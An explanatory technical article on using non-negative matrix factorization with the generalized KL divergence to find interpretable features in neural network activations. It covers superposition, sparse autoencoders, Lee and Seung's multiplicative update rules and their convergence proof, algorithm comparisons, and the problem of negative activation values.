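# Non-negative matrix factorization with the KL divergence for neural activations, and the problem of negative values

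## Neural activations, and what factoring them is meant to reveal

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Applied to word counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document, it tends to return groups of words that occur together and how much of each group every document contains. *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2000) analyses two procedures for finding the factors, one of which minimises the generalized Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two sets of non-negative numbers. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have since applied NMF to tables of activations, the values a network's units take while it runs. They hope the resulting groups will be easier to understand than the individual units.

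### From one neuron to a table

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation, which roughly measures how strongly the neuron responds to that input. One of the simplest activation functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

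Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer, called the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a running sum of the vector that represents the token itself and the output of every network component. The components are attention blocks, which mostly bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which work on each token separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), MLP blocks often transform features or retrieve facts.

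An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with an activation function between them. Write r for the residual stream at one token, σ for the activation function, kᵢ for the i-th row of the first matrix and pᵢ for the i-th column of the second. Leaving out constant terms, and the extra gate that many recent models include, the layer computes

aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · r) for each neuron i, and then

output = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ + …

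Each neuron has a pattern kᵢ that excites it and a fixed vector pᵢ that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation aᵢ. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

The phrase "MLP activations" means the numbers aᵢ, between the two matrices, and not the output that the layer adds to the stream. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons special directions in the space of possible activations. The residual stream has no such directions, because one could rotate all its coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a space with special directions has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for such spaces. Arora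 and colleagues measured a practical consequence when they looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They needed about a hundred times fewer units among the MLP activations than among the coordinates of the MLP output. The axes also matter for NMF, because rotating a non-negative table usually introduces negative numbers.

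To build the activation matrix V, a researcher runs the network on a body of text and records the activations of one MLP layer at every token, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses this layout. Image networks need one more step because they apply the same detectors at every position in an image, which produces a three-dimensional block of activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an early and influential article, flattens this block into a matrix of positions and detectors, so each column of V corresponds to an image patch instead of a token.

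### Why not read the neurons one at a time

One way to explain a network is to label each neuron, which is a row of V. This works for neurons that fire for one kind of thing, such as curves or floppy ears in image networks, but it often fails because one neuron fires for several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports a neuron in its own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

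Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation. A network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap, so some neurons must help represent several features. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others that overlap with it appear faintly active too. But if each feature is rare, few are active at once and the interference seldom does much harm. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this as an ordering of sizes, with far fewer active features than neurons on any one input and far fewer neurons than features overall.

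The original demonstration used tiny networks and invented data. In one case Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze five features, some more important than others, through two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. (Neither of the last two arrangements is possible with non-negative numbers alone, since a direction and its opposite cannot both have only non-negative coordinates, and nor can all the corners of a pentagon centred on zero.)

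It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis there, and point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Their network has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens otherwise, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two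 meanings, even though the example contains no overlapping directions.

There is also evidence that neurons are better units than their reputation suggests. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on verb agreement, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and the learned features that most researchers use instead gave a similarly compact result. But the few neurons that can account for a behaviour may also do other things, and a neuron that helps with plural verbs and also fires on Korean text is still hard to label.

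### What would count as a feature

"Feature" has no settled definition, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human would recognise, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. The second excludes properties that a network might use but humans have no word for. They leaned towards the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

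Bricken and colleagues judge candidate features by three criteria. Researchers should be able to describe the inputs on which a feature is active, and the description should hold across varied data. The feature should also have an understandable effect on later layers, consistent with that description. Together, the features should account for a good part of what the layer does. Shafran and colleagues test the first two criteria. In concept detection, the feature must be more active on sentences that express its label than on neutral ones. In concept steering, the researcher amplifies the feature while the model writes, and checks whether the text expresses the label more strongly while remaining coherent.

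The second test matters more, because a pattern of neurons may track a topic accurately without affecting what the model writes about it. The pattern's label would then describe the data more than the network.

### The factorization on a small table

Suppose an MLP layer had only three neurons, and a researcher recorded them on four tokens. The numbers here are invented.

| V | kitten | lion | truck | jaguar |
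|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Neuron 2 fires on everything and, taken alone, is a puzzle. Factorization looks for a feature matrix W and a coefficient matrix H whose product comes close to V, written V ≈ WH. The researcher chooses the number of features, called the rank k. For k = 2, these two matrices reproduce the table exactly:

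| W | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 |

| H | kitten | lion | truck | jaguar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each column of W is a group of neurons that fire together in fixed proportions. Each column of H gives the recipe for one token. The recipe for "jaguar" is two helpings of feature 1 and one of feature 2:

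2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3),

which is the last column of V. Reading along the rows of H instead, feature 1 is active on "kitten", "lion" and "jaguar", so a person might label it "animals", and feature 2 might be "vehicles". The word "jaguar" can mean either. The puzzle of neuron 2 goes away as well, since it belongs to both groups, and on "jaguar" two units of its activation come from the first group and one from the second. The labels are the researcher's own, of course. The algebra supplies only the groups and the places where they are active.

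W also helps show how a feature affects the network's output, because each neuron in the feature writes a fixed vector to the residual stream. Adding one unit of feature 1 to the activations therefore adds 2p₁ + p₂ to the residual stream, whatever the token. Shafran and colleagues consider this link to the model's weights a main advantage of factoring MLP activations. The steering test is needed to find out how the later layers respond to the addition.

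Real data never fits exactly, so a fitting procedure has to weigh the errors in different entries of V against one another, and the KL divergence is one way to do this. The rank is usually far smaller than the number of neurons. Plain NMF needs a smaller rank because, with as many features as neurons, W could assign one neuron to each feature and H could copy V, which would fit the data perfectly without revealing any structure in it.

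Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to summarise a table, also writes the table as a product of two factors. PCA requires its components to be at right angles and allows negative numbers in both factors, so one component can subtract activity that another adds. NMF doesn't allow negative numbers in either factor, so no feature can cancel what another contributes to a token.

### Sparse autoencoders, and the trouble with signs

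Since 2023 the usual tool for finding features in language models has instead been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active features. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer vector of codes, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each code by the corresponding feature's direction, then adds up the results and a constant. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the codes, and the second penalty keeps most codes at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, varying the number of features from 512 to 131,072.

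That last number is much of the reason for the method's popularity. Sharkey and colleagues report that PCA and NMF, both once common for this work, are no longer the predominant methods for language models because they cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions. If superposition is real and extensive, a factorization with a few hundred features can recover at best a coarse grouping of the features in the model. SAEs have problems too. Sharkey and colleagues note that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

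Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and NMF have a similar structure. In the standard SAE, the codes correspond to H and are never negative because they pass through a ReLU. The decoder's directions correspond to W, but unlike W they can have negative entries, so an SAE can reconstruct activations of either sign.

NMF cannot reproduce negative entries in V, because W and H are non-negative and so is their product. This is not a problem for networks whose neurons all end in a ReLU, since their activations are never negative, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recommends NMF for such networks partly for that reason. In most transformers, however, both the MLP activations and the residual stream contain positive and negative values. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) notes that NMF is usually regarded as giving the most interpretable results, but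 rejects it for a model that handles both images and text because the representations have negative entries. Barez and colleagues reject classical NMF for neural activations in general for the same reason, and warn that preprocessing the data to remove negative values may distort its structure. The question is whether NMF, which produces readable parts because it excludes negative numbers, can still find such parts in data with many negative values, and how much of the method would remain after changing it or the data to make that possible.

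## The KL divergence and Lee and Seung's update rules

The KL version of NMF uses the generalized KL divergence to measure the misfit between V and WH. The algorithm searches for the W and H that minimize this divergence by repeatedly multiplying their entries by non-negative numbers. Both the divergence and the updates depend on the data being non-negative.

### What one misfit costs

Write v for one entry of V, the activation of one neuron on one token, and y for the same entry of the reconstruction WH. The cost of that entry is

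d(v, y) = v log(v/y) − v + y,

with the natural logarithm. The generalized KL divergence of V from WH is the sum of these costs over all neurons and tokens. Each cost is zero when y = v and positive otherwise. Its slope, as y changes, is 1 − v/y, which is negative while y is too small and positive once y is too large.

The ordinary KL divergence compares two probability distributions and has only the logarithmic term. That term keeps falling as y grows, so minimising it alone would send the coefficients to infinity instead of bringing y close to v, as Cho (2025) points out in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. Adding y penalises overshooting, and subtracting v makes the divergence zero when the fit is perfect. If V and WH have the same total, the two extra terms cancel.

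For an activation of 1, the costs compare with squared error as follows.

| Reconstruction y | KL cost | Squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 3.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1.99 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Squared error is the same for an undershoot and an overshoot of equal size. The KL cost is higher for the undershoot, and it becomes infinite if y reaches zero while v is positive. In the opposite case, where v is zero and y is not, the convention is to count v log(v/y) as zero, and the cost is just y. A reconstruction may therefore give a silent neuron a little activity at little cost, but it may not leave out a neuron that fires, however weakly. (Exchanging v and y also changes the result, which is why Lee and Seung call the measure a divergence and not a distance.)

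### The Poisson reading

The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, such as the photons that reach a detector in one second. If the expected count is y, the probability of counting exactly v events is yᵛe⁻ʸ/v!, and its logarithm is

log P(v) = v log y − y − log v!

Comparing this with the cost above gives

d(v, y) = −log P(v) + (v log v − v − log v!).

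The part in brackets depends only on the data, so minimising the generalized KL divergence is the same as finding the W and H that make the observed table most probable, if each entry is an independent Poisson count with its mean given by WH. The method began in this form, when Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, maximised the sum of V log(WH) − WH over all entries, which is the Poisson log-likelihood without the log v! term.

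A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. An entry with mean 100 typically differs from its mean by about 10, and an entry with mean 1 by about 1, so larger entries have more absolute noise but less relative noise. The Poisson distribution is a sensible model for the number of times a word occurs in a document. *Topic models*, which describe each document as a mixture of word distributions, are fitted to similar counts. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization Algorithms Generally Improve Topic Model Fits* (2021) proposes fitting them through Poisson NMF because its constraints are simpler.

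Activations aren't counts, but Hien and Gillis (2020), in *Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, suggest that each entry in non-integer data could be the average of several Poisson samples. This interpretation is hard to apply to a neuron, because a network that runs twice on the same text normally produces the same activations, which leaves nothing to average. The noise in a factored activation matrix is whatever the k features fail to capture, and there is no obvious reason for its variance to equal the mean, as it would for Poisson noise.

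The assumption is a little weaker than it seems, though, because it only requires the variance to be proportional to the mean. Multiplying all of V by a constant multiplies every cost by that constant and leaves the best factors unchanged, apart from their scale. A researcher could check for this proportionality on a given layer by comparing the size of the errors with the size of the reconstruction.

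Squared error also corresponds to a probabilistic model, in which every entry has Gaussian noise of the same variance. Hien and Gillis consider this model less reasonable for non-negative data, because Gaussian noise would sometimes produce negative entries. Neither model describes how activations arise, so choosing between them mostly means deciding which errors matter. The choice may make little difference, since Lee and Seung reported in the 1999 paper that a squared-error version found similar parts of faces, and they thought the exact objective less crucial than the non-negativity constraints.

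### The two rules

Let i stand for a neuron, j for a token and s for a feature, and let Y = WH be the current reconstruction. The fitting procedure starts from random positive numbers in W and H and alternates between two updates:

Hₛⱼ ← Hₛⱼ × [Σᵢ Wᵢₛ (Vᵢⱼ / Yᵢⱼ)] / [Σᵢ Wᵢₛ]

Wᵢₛ ← Wᵢₛ × [Σⱼ Hₛⱼ (Vᵢⱼ / Yᵢⱼ)] / [Σⱼ Hₛⱼ]

with a fresh Y after each one. The ratio Vᵢⱼ/Yᵢⱼ is above 1 where the reconstruction is too low and below 1 where it is too high. The first rule multiplies each coefficient by a weighted average of these ratios over the neurons, and the weights are the neurons' places in the feature. If the neurons of feature s are mostly too low on token j, the coefficient grows. The second rule does the same for a neuron's place in a feature, averaging over tokens. When the fit is perfect, all the ratios are 1 and nothing changes.

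If V, W and H are non-negative, the multipliers are too, so the updates keep W and H non-negative. The procedure needs no separate step to remove negative numbers and no step size to tune.

The absence of a step size is slightly deceptive. Ordinary gradient descent would change a coefficient by some small η times the downhill slope:

Hₛⱼ ← Hₛⱼ + η [Σᵢ Wᵢₛ (Vᵢⱼ / Yᵢⱼ) − Σᵢ Wᵢₛ].

Setting η = Hₛⱼ / Σᵢ Wᵢₛ makes the subtracted term cancel the old value of Hₛⱼ, leaving the first rule. So the multiplicative update is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. Because these steps are not small, Lee and Seung find it surprising that they never raise the divergence.

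The scale of the features is arbitrary, because doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves WH unchanged. The 1999 version removes this ambiguity by rescaling each column of W to sum to 1, which makes the denominator of the first rule equal to 1.

Squared error also has a pair of update rules with the same structure. The update for H multiplies each entry of H by the ratio of the matching entries of WᵀV and WᵀWH, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.

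The update rule for H is older than NMF. According to Hien and Gillis, Richardson derived it to restore images and Lucy derived it to correct observations in statistical astronomy, and in both cases only one factor was unknown. Lee and Seung rederived it in matrix form and used it to update both factors in turn.

### Why the divergence never rises

Each column of H affects the reconstruction of one token only, so for a fixed W the problem splits into a small problem for each token. Let v now be a whole column of V, h its current coefficients and y = Wh its current reconstruction. Let h′ be any candidate replacement for h, with reconstruction y′ = Wh′. Apart from terms that do not depend on h′, the divergence is

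F(h′) = Σᵢ [y′ᵢ − vᵢ log y′ᵢ].

The term log y′ᵢ makes F hard to minimise directly. Since y′ᵢ is the sum of Wᵢₛh′ₛ over all features, its logarithm depends jointly on all the coefficients, and setting the slopes to zero gives equations with no simple solution. Lee and Seung instead use an auxiliary function G, which is never below F, equals F at the current h, and is easy to minimise. Any h′ that lowers G from its value at the current h therefore cannot increase F.

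To build G, take each feature's share of the current reconstruction of neuron i:

αᵢₛ = Wᵢₛhₛ / yᵢ.

For each neuron these shares add up to 1. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. With the shares as weights, it gives

log y′ᵢ = log Σₛ αᵢₛ (Wᵢₛh′ₛ / αᵢₛ) ≥ Σₛ αᵢₛ log(Wᵢₛh′ₛ / αᵢₛ).

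The next step is to multiply both sides by −vᵢ, and this is where the proof needs non-negative data. Cho, who writes the argument out line by line, notes the condition vᵢ ≥ 0 at this point. If it holds, the inequality turns round:

−vᵢ log y′ᵢ ≤ −vᵢ Σₛ αᵢₛ log(Wᵢₛh′ₛ / αᵢₛ).

(If vᵢ were negative, the inequality would not turn round, and the right-hand side would be a floor under that term of F instead of a ceiling.) Adding y′ᵢ to both sides and summing over the neurons gives F on the left, and on the right

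G(h′) = Σᵢ [y′ᵢ − vᵢ Σₛ αᵢₛ log(Wᵢₛh′ₛ / αᵢₛ)].

At h′ = h every Wᵢₛhₛ/αᵢₛ is equal to yᵢ, so G and F agree there. Each coefficient now sits inside a logarithm of its own. Setting the slope of G to zero for each one separately gives

Σᵢ Wᵢₛ − (1/h′ₛ) Σᵢ vᵢαᵢₛ = 0, and so h′ₛ = Σᵢ vᵢαᵢₛ / Σᵢ Wᵢₛ.

Putting the definition of αᵢₛ back in turns this into the update rule for H. And since h′ minimises G,

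F(h′) ≤ G(h′) ≤ G(h) = F(h).

The same argument with the roles of W and H exchanged covers the other rule.

The formula for h′ₛ divides the activation vᵢ of each neuron among the features in proportion to their current shares. It then adds up what each feature has received and divides by the feature's own total. The expectation-maximization algorithm follows the same pattern, alternating between assigning data to hidden causes and re-estimating the causes. Because the shares for each neuron add up to 1, the update distributes exactly the neuron's activation, so after every update of H, each column of WH has the same total as the matching column of V. Hien and Gillis prove this property and its counterpart for W and the row totals.

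### One update by hand

Take two neurons with activations v = (4, 2) on some token, and two features. Feature 1 is (1, 1) and involves both neurons equally. Feature 2 is (0, 1) and involves only the second. Starting from h = (1, 1), the reconstruction is

1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 2).

The reconstruction already fits the second neuron but is far too low for the first. The divergence is 4 log 4 − 4 + 1, or about 2.55.

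Only feature 1 contributes to the first neuron, so it receives all 4 units of that neuron's activation. The two features contribute equally to the second neuron and receive 1 unit each. Feature 1 now has 5 units and feature 2 has 1. Dividing these totals by the sums of the features' entries, 2 and 1, gives the new coefficients h = (5/2, 1/1) = (2.5, 1).

The reconstruction is now (2.5, 3.5), and the divergence is about 0.76. The reconstruction's total has risen from 3 to 6, which is the total of the data. The second neuron fits worse than before because feature 1 raises both neurons, but the first neuron's fit improves by more.

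Another update gives h ≈ (2.71, 0.57) and a divergence of about 0.56. Further updates approach h = (3, 0), the best non-negative solution for these two features, which gives the reconstruction (3, 3) and a divergence of about 0.34. The activations could be fitted exactly with h = (4, −2), which is four times feature 1 minus twice feature 2 to remove the excess on the second neuron, but NMF doesn't allow the negative entry. A full factorization would instead change W to reduce the error, perhaps towards a feature in which the first neuron is twice as strong as the second.

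The second coefficient never reaches its limit, and after ten updates it is still about 0.017. In *Algorithms for nonnegative matrix and tensor factorizations*, Kim, He and Park (2013) describe the same tendency in the squared-error rules, whose factors typically contain fewer zeros than those of competing methods. This makes features harder to interpret, because every neuron in the layer may have at least a small weight in a column of W, and the reader has to choose a cut-off before listing the neurons that belong to the feature.

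### What steady descent does not guarantee

The updates never increase the divergence, which cannot fall below zero, so its value must converge. This does not prove that the updates converge to a locally optimal factorization, although Lee and Seung concluded that they do. Févotte and Idier (2010) explain in *Algorithms for nonnegative matrix factorization with the β-divergence* that an algorithm can lower the divergence at every step without approaching a point that meets the conditions for an optimum, and can also approach such a point without lowering the divergence at every step.

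The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions require the slope of the divergence with respect to each positive entry of W and H to be zero. For each entry equal to zero, the slope must be zero or positive, so that raising the entry would not lower the divergence.

Multiplicative updates can violate the second condition because they can't change a coefficient that is zero. Suppose the two neurons in the example had activations v = (2, 4) instead. The coefficients h = (2, 2) would then fit exactly. But if the search starts from h = (1, 0), the first update gives (3, 0) and later updates leave it there, even though raising the second coefficient slightly would lower the divergence.

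Starting from strictly positive numbers avoids this trap, but the updates may still fail to converge to a KKT point. Hien and Gillis cite numerical evidence of this, and a published example in which the updates converge to a point that isn't one. The ratio V/Y is also undefined wherever the reconstruction is exactly zero. Replacing any entry that falls below some tiny positive number ε with ε fixes both problems. Every limit point of the updates then meets the KKT conditions for the slightly altered problem, and Hien and Gillis show that its best divergence is hardly worse than the original's when ε is small enough. They recommend setting ε to the smallest difference the computer can represent reliably.

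Even a proper KKT point need not be the best factorization. The divergence is convex (bowl-shaped) in H for a fixed W, and in W for a fixed H, but not in both together. For example, if the matrix has the single entry 1, the factors 2 and ½ fit it exactly, and so do ½ and 2, but the midpoint between these solutions, 1.25 and 1.25, gives a product of about 1.56. Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) note in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that even deciding whether an exact non-negative factorization of a given rank exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can be expected to find the global optimum in general. Practitioners usually run the updates from several random starts and keep the best result.

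In practice, different starts and algorithms may disagree less than the theory allows. Lu and colleagues compared the factors from different squared-error algorithms in more than 400 experimental settings, and found distinct local optima in only four. In the rest, the algorithms that reached similar errors had found either the same factors, up to reordering and rescaling, or rotated versions of them. Two factorizations related by a rotation reproduce the data equally well but group the neurons differently, so a researcher might label their features differently.

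### Large activations and small ones

KL and squared error differ most in how they weigh large entries against small ones. Multiplying both v and y by a number λ multiplies the KL divergence by λ and the squared error by λ². Févotte and Idier state this rule for a family of divergences that includes both. When a reconstruction is 10% too low, the KL divergence is therefore proportional to v, and the squared error is proportional to v².

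| Activation | KL cost | Squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0054 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 100 |

When the reconstruction is off by the same percentage at activations of 10 and 1, the KL divergence is 10 times as large for the activation of 10, and the squared error is 100 times as large. For small errors, the KL divergence is close to (v − y)²/(2v), the squared error divided by twice the activation, where v is the activation and y is its reconstruction. This agrees with the Poisson interpretation, in which larger entries are expected to have larger errors.

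The difference becomes serious in a layer with a few very large activations. If one neuron has an activation of 100 on some token, a thousand others have an activation of 1, and all of them are reconstructed 10% too low, then the large neuron accounts for 91% of the loss under squared error but only 9% under KL. With a limited number of features, a squared-error fit will tend to use some of them to reconstruct the large neuron accurately, leaving fewer to capture the pattern across the other thousand.

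This favours KL if the large values are a quirk of the layer and carry little information about the input. But there is also an argument for squared error, because a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation. If two neurons' output vectors are equally long, an error of 10 at a large activation changes the stream ten times as much as an error of 1 at a small one. If all the output vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, the squared error in the activations would be exactly proportional to the squared error in the layer's output. Real output vectors don't meet these conditions, but squared error is probably still the better guide to how much a reconstruction disturbs the rest of the network. KL is better suited to finding patterns of co-activation that include weakly active neurons.

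KL still favours large values, but less than squared error does. Févotte and Idier also discuss the Itakura-Saito divergence, v/y − log(v/y) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of v to y and so treats a 10% misfit the same at every size. In a piano recording, it picked out the hammers hitting the strings and the faint residual noise, which the KL and squared-error factorizations missed or badly degraded. *Efficient Algorithms for Regularized Nonnegative Scale-invariant Low-rank Approximation Models* (2024) recommends it for separating sounds, because quiet frequency bands can matter as much to a listener as loud ones. But it is a poor choice for ReLU layers, because it is infinite whenever v is zero and y is not, and ReLUs often output exact zeros.

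A simpler way to stop a few neurons from dominating is to divide each row of V by its average before the factorization. Under either cost function, this reduces the influence of neurons whose activations are always large, but not of neurons whose activations spike occasionally.

### Faster algorithms

Multiplicative updates have a reputation for being slow. *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2014) reports that they converge slowly on high-dimensional data and get stuck in poor local optima, and proposes an alternative that needs no more computation per step. Multiplicative updates are known to be slow for squared error, where Kim and colleagues report much faster convergence from hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), which solves for one feature at a time and sets any negative results to zero.

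The best algorithm for the KL divergence depends on the data. Hien and Gillis compared seven algorithms using the same random starts and the same running time. On audio recordings, the multiplicative updates reached the lowest divergence in 89 of 120 runs. Cyclic coordinate descent, which adjusts one entry at a time, was best in 51 of 60 runs on images and 37 of 60 on documents. The 2014 primal-dual method did reasonably well on audio but came sixth or last in every document run. Block mirror descent never came first on real data, although its factors provably converge to a single stationary point once a small ε is in place.

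Lesens, Cohen and Uçar (2026), in *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain why Lee and Seung's update rules are hard to improve on. The auxiliary function G lies above the divergence everywhere and has a separate term for each coefficient, which makes it easy to minimise. They prove that no other function with both properties fits the divergence more closely, so an algorithm that improves on G has to give up one of these properties.

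Their own algorithm, KL-HALS, approximates the divergence near the current point by a quadratic function that includes the interactions between coefficients, and minimises this function with a generalised form of HALS. Each round takes on the order of k² operations for every entry of V, compared with k for the multiplicative updates. The version that takes full steps is not guaranteed to decrease the divergence, while a more cautious version is, but it was slower on every dataset they tried.

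In tests by Lesens and colleagues, KL-HALS was clearly the best on a Louis Armstrong recording and reached the lowest divergences on a collection of 24 document tables. The multiplicative updates were the fastest on a piano recording. Plain HALS did best on four image datasets, even though it minimises squared error and every algorithm was scored by its KL divergence. Lesens and colleagues suggest that the two objectives behave almost alike on such images. HALS did worst by a wide margin on the document tables, where fewer than 2% of the entries were non-zero. The choice of objective thus seems to matter more for sparse tables, which is relevant to ReLU layers in which most neurons are inactive on most tokens.

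Sparse tables can also be factorized with much less computation. An entry with v = 0 adds only y to the divergence, and the sum of all the y's can be computed from the column totals of W and the row totals of H. The program therefore has to compute the individual entries of WH only where V is non-zero. All the leading KL algorithms, including the multiplicative updates, can use this shortcut, except the primal-dual type.

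None of these benchmarks includes neural activations, and most use ranks well below the hundreds of features that a researcher might want from an MLP layer. KL-HALS began to slow down at around 50 features. On a table of verbs, it was clearly the best method at rank 10, but at rank 80 it was too slow to compete, and accelerated variants of the multiplicative updates did better. For a factorization with several hundred features, the multiplicative rules with a small ε, or one of their accelerated variants, are still a sensible place to start.

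## When non-negative factors are parts, and when they are not

A low divergence means that W and H reproduce the activations well. It doesn't guarantee that the columns of W are parts that a person would recognise or that the network uses. The case for expecting parts comes from Lee and Seung's 1999 paper, and it has four steps:

1. Every entry of W and H is zero or more, so features can only add to one another.
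2. No feature can therefore cancel what another contributes.
3. Each feature therefore tends to cover a limited region, such as a patch of pixels or a small group of neurons.
4. A feature that covers a limited region tends to be a meaningful part.

The first two steps follow from the definition. The last two are tendencies, which hold for some data and fail for others.

### Lee and Seung's faces

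Lee and Seung's best-known evidence came from 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned by hand on a grid of 19 × 19 pixels. V had 361 rows, one for each pixel, and a column for each face. They factored V with k = 49 and compared the result with 49 components each from PCA and vector quantization. The PCA components had positive and negative regions, and some resembled distorted whole faces. Vector quantization, which replaces each face with the closest of a set of prototypes, gave 49 whole faces. The NMF components were small patches that resembled mouths, noses and other features in several shapes and positions, and only some of them contributed to each face.

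NMF favours patches of a face because its components can only be added, so none can cancel part of another. If a component contained both a smile and a pair of glasses, every face built from it would have both. A component is therefore useful for many faces only if its pixels tend to be bright together. Zeros in an activation matrix constrain features in the same way. If a neuron is at zero on some token and the fit is exact, every feature active on that token must have zero weight on that neuron.

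But this pressure does not exclude whole faces. A prototype in vector quantization is an average of photographs, so it has no negative entries, and neither does the matrix that assigns faces to prototypes. Vector quantization is therefore a non-negative factorization with an extra restriction on H. The first two steps of the argument apply to it, yet all its components are whole faces.

The same paper includes an experiment on text, which is closer to the case of language models. Lee and Seung counted how often each of 15,276 words appeared in 30,991 encyclopedia articles and factored the table of counts with k = 200. The word "lead" had a high weight in two features, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". Researchers hope to separate the unrelated meanings of a polysemantic neuron into different features in the same way. Lee and Seung did not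 claim that non-negativity was sufficient for this. They expected NMF to struggle with images of objects seen from very different angles, or objects with many moving parts.

### Faces without parts

NMF can fail to find parts in ordinary faces too. Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, applied it to the ORL collection, which has ten photographs of each of 40 people, and obtained components that covered the whole face. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, repeated both this experiment and Lee and Seung's, and got the same results. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) also reports mostly holistic features on ORL, both from NMF and from an autoencoder with non-negative weights. But Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization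 for Signal and Data Analytics*, found parts again when they ran Lee and Seung's updates on 13,232 photographs from a third collection.

Hoyer reports that the usual explanation is that the ORL photographs are less well aligned. If the mouth falls on different pixels in different photographs, no fixed group of pixels represents the mouth. Each row of V is the same neuron on every token, so activations don't have this alignment problem. A network would have an equivalent problem if a concept excited different neurons in different contexts, because no single column of W could capture it.

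Hoyer's remedy was to require a chosen level of sparseness in the columns of W, the rows of H, or both. For a vector x with n entries, the measure is

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

Sparseness equals 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries are equal. A feature that involves two of four neurons equally, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores about 0.59. On the ORL face images, raising the required sparseness of the columns of W from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the learned features from whole faces to local parts.

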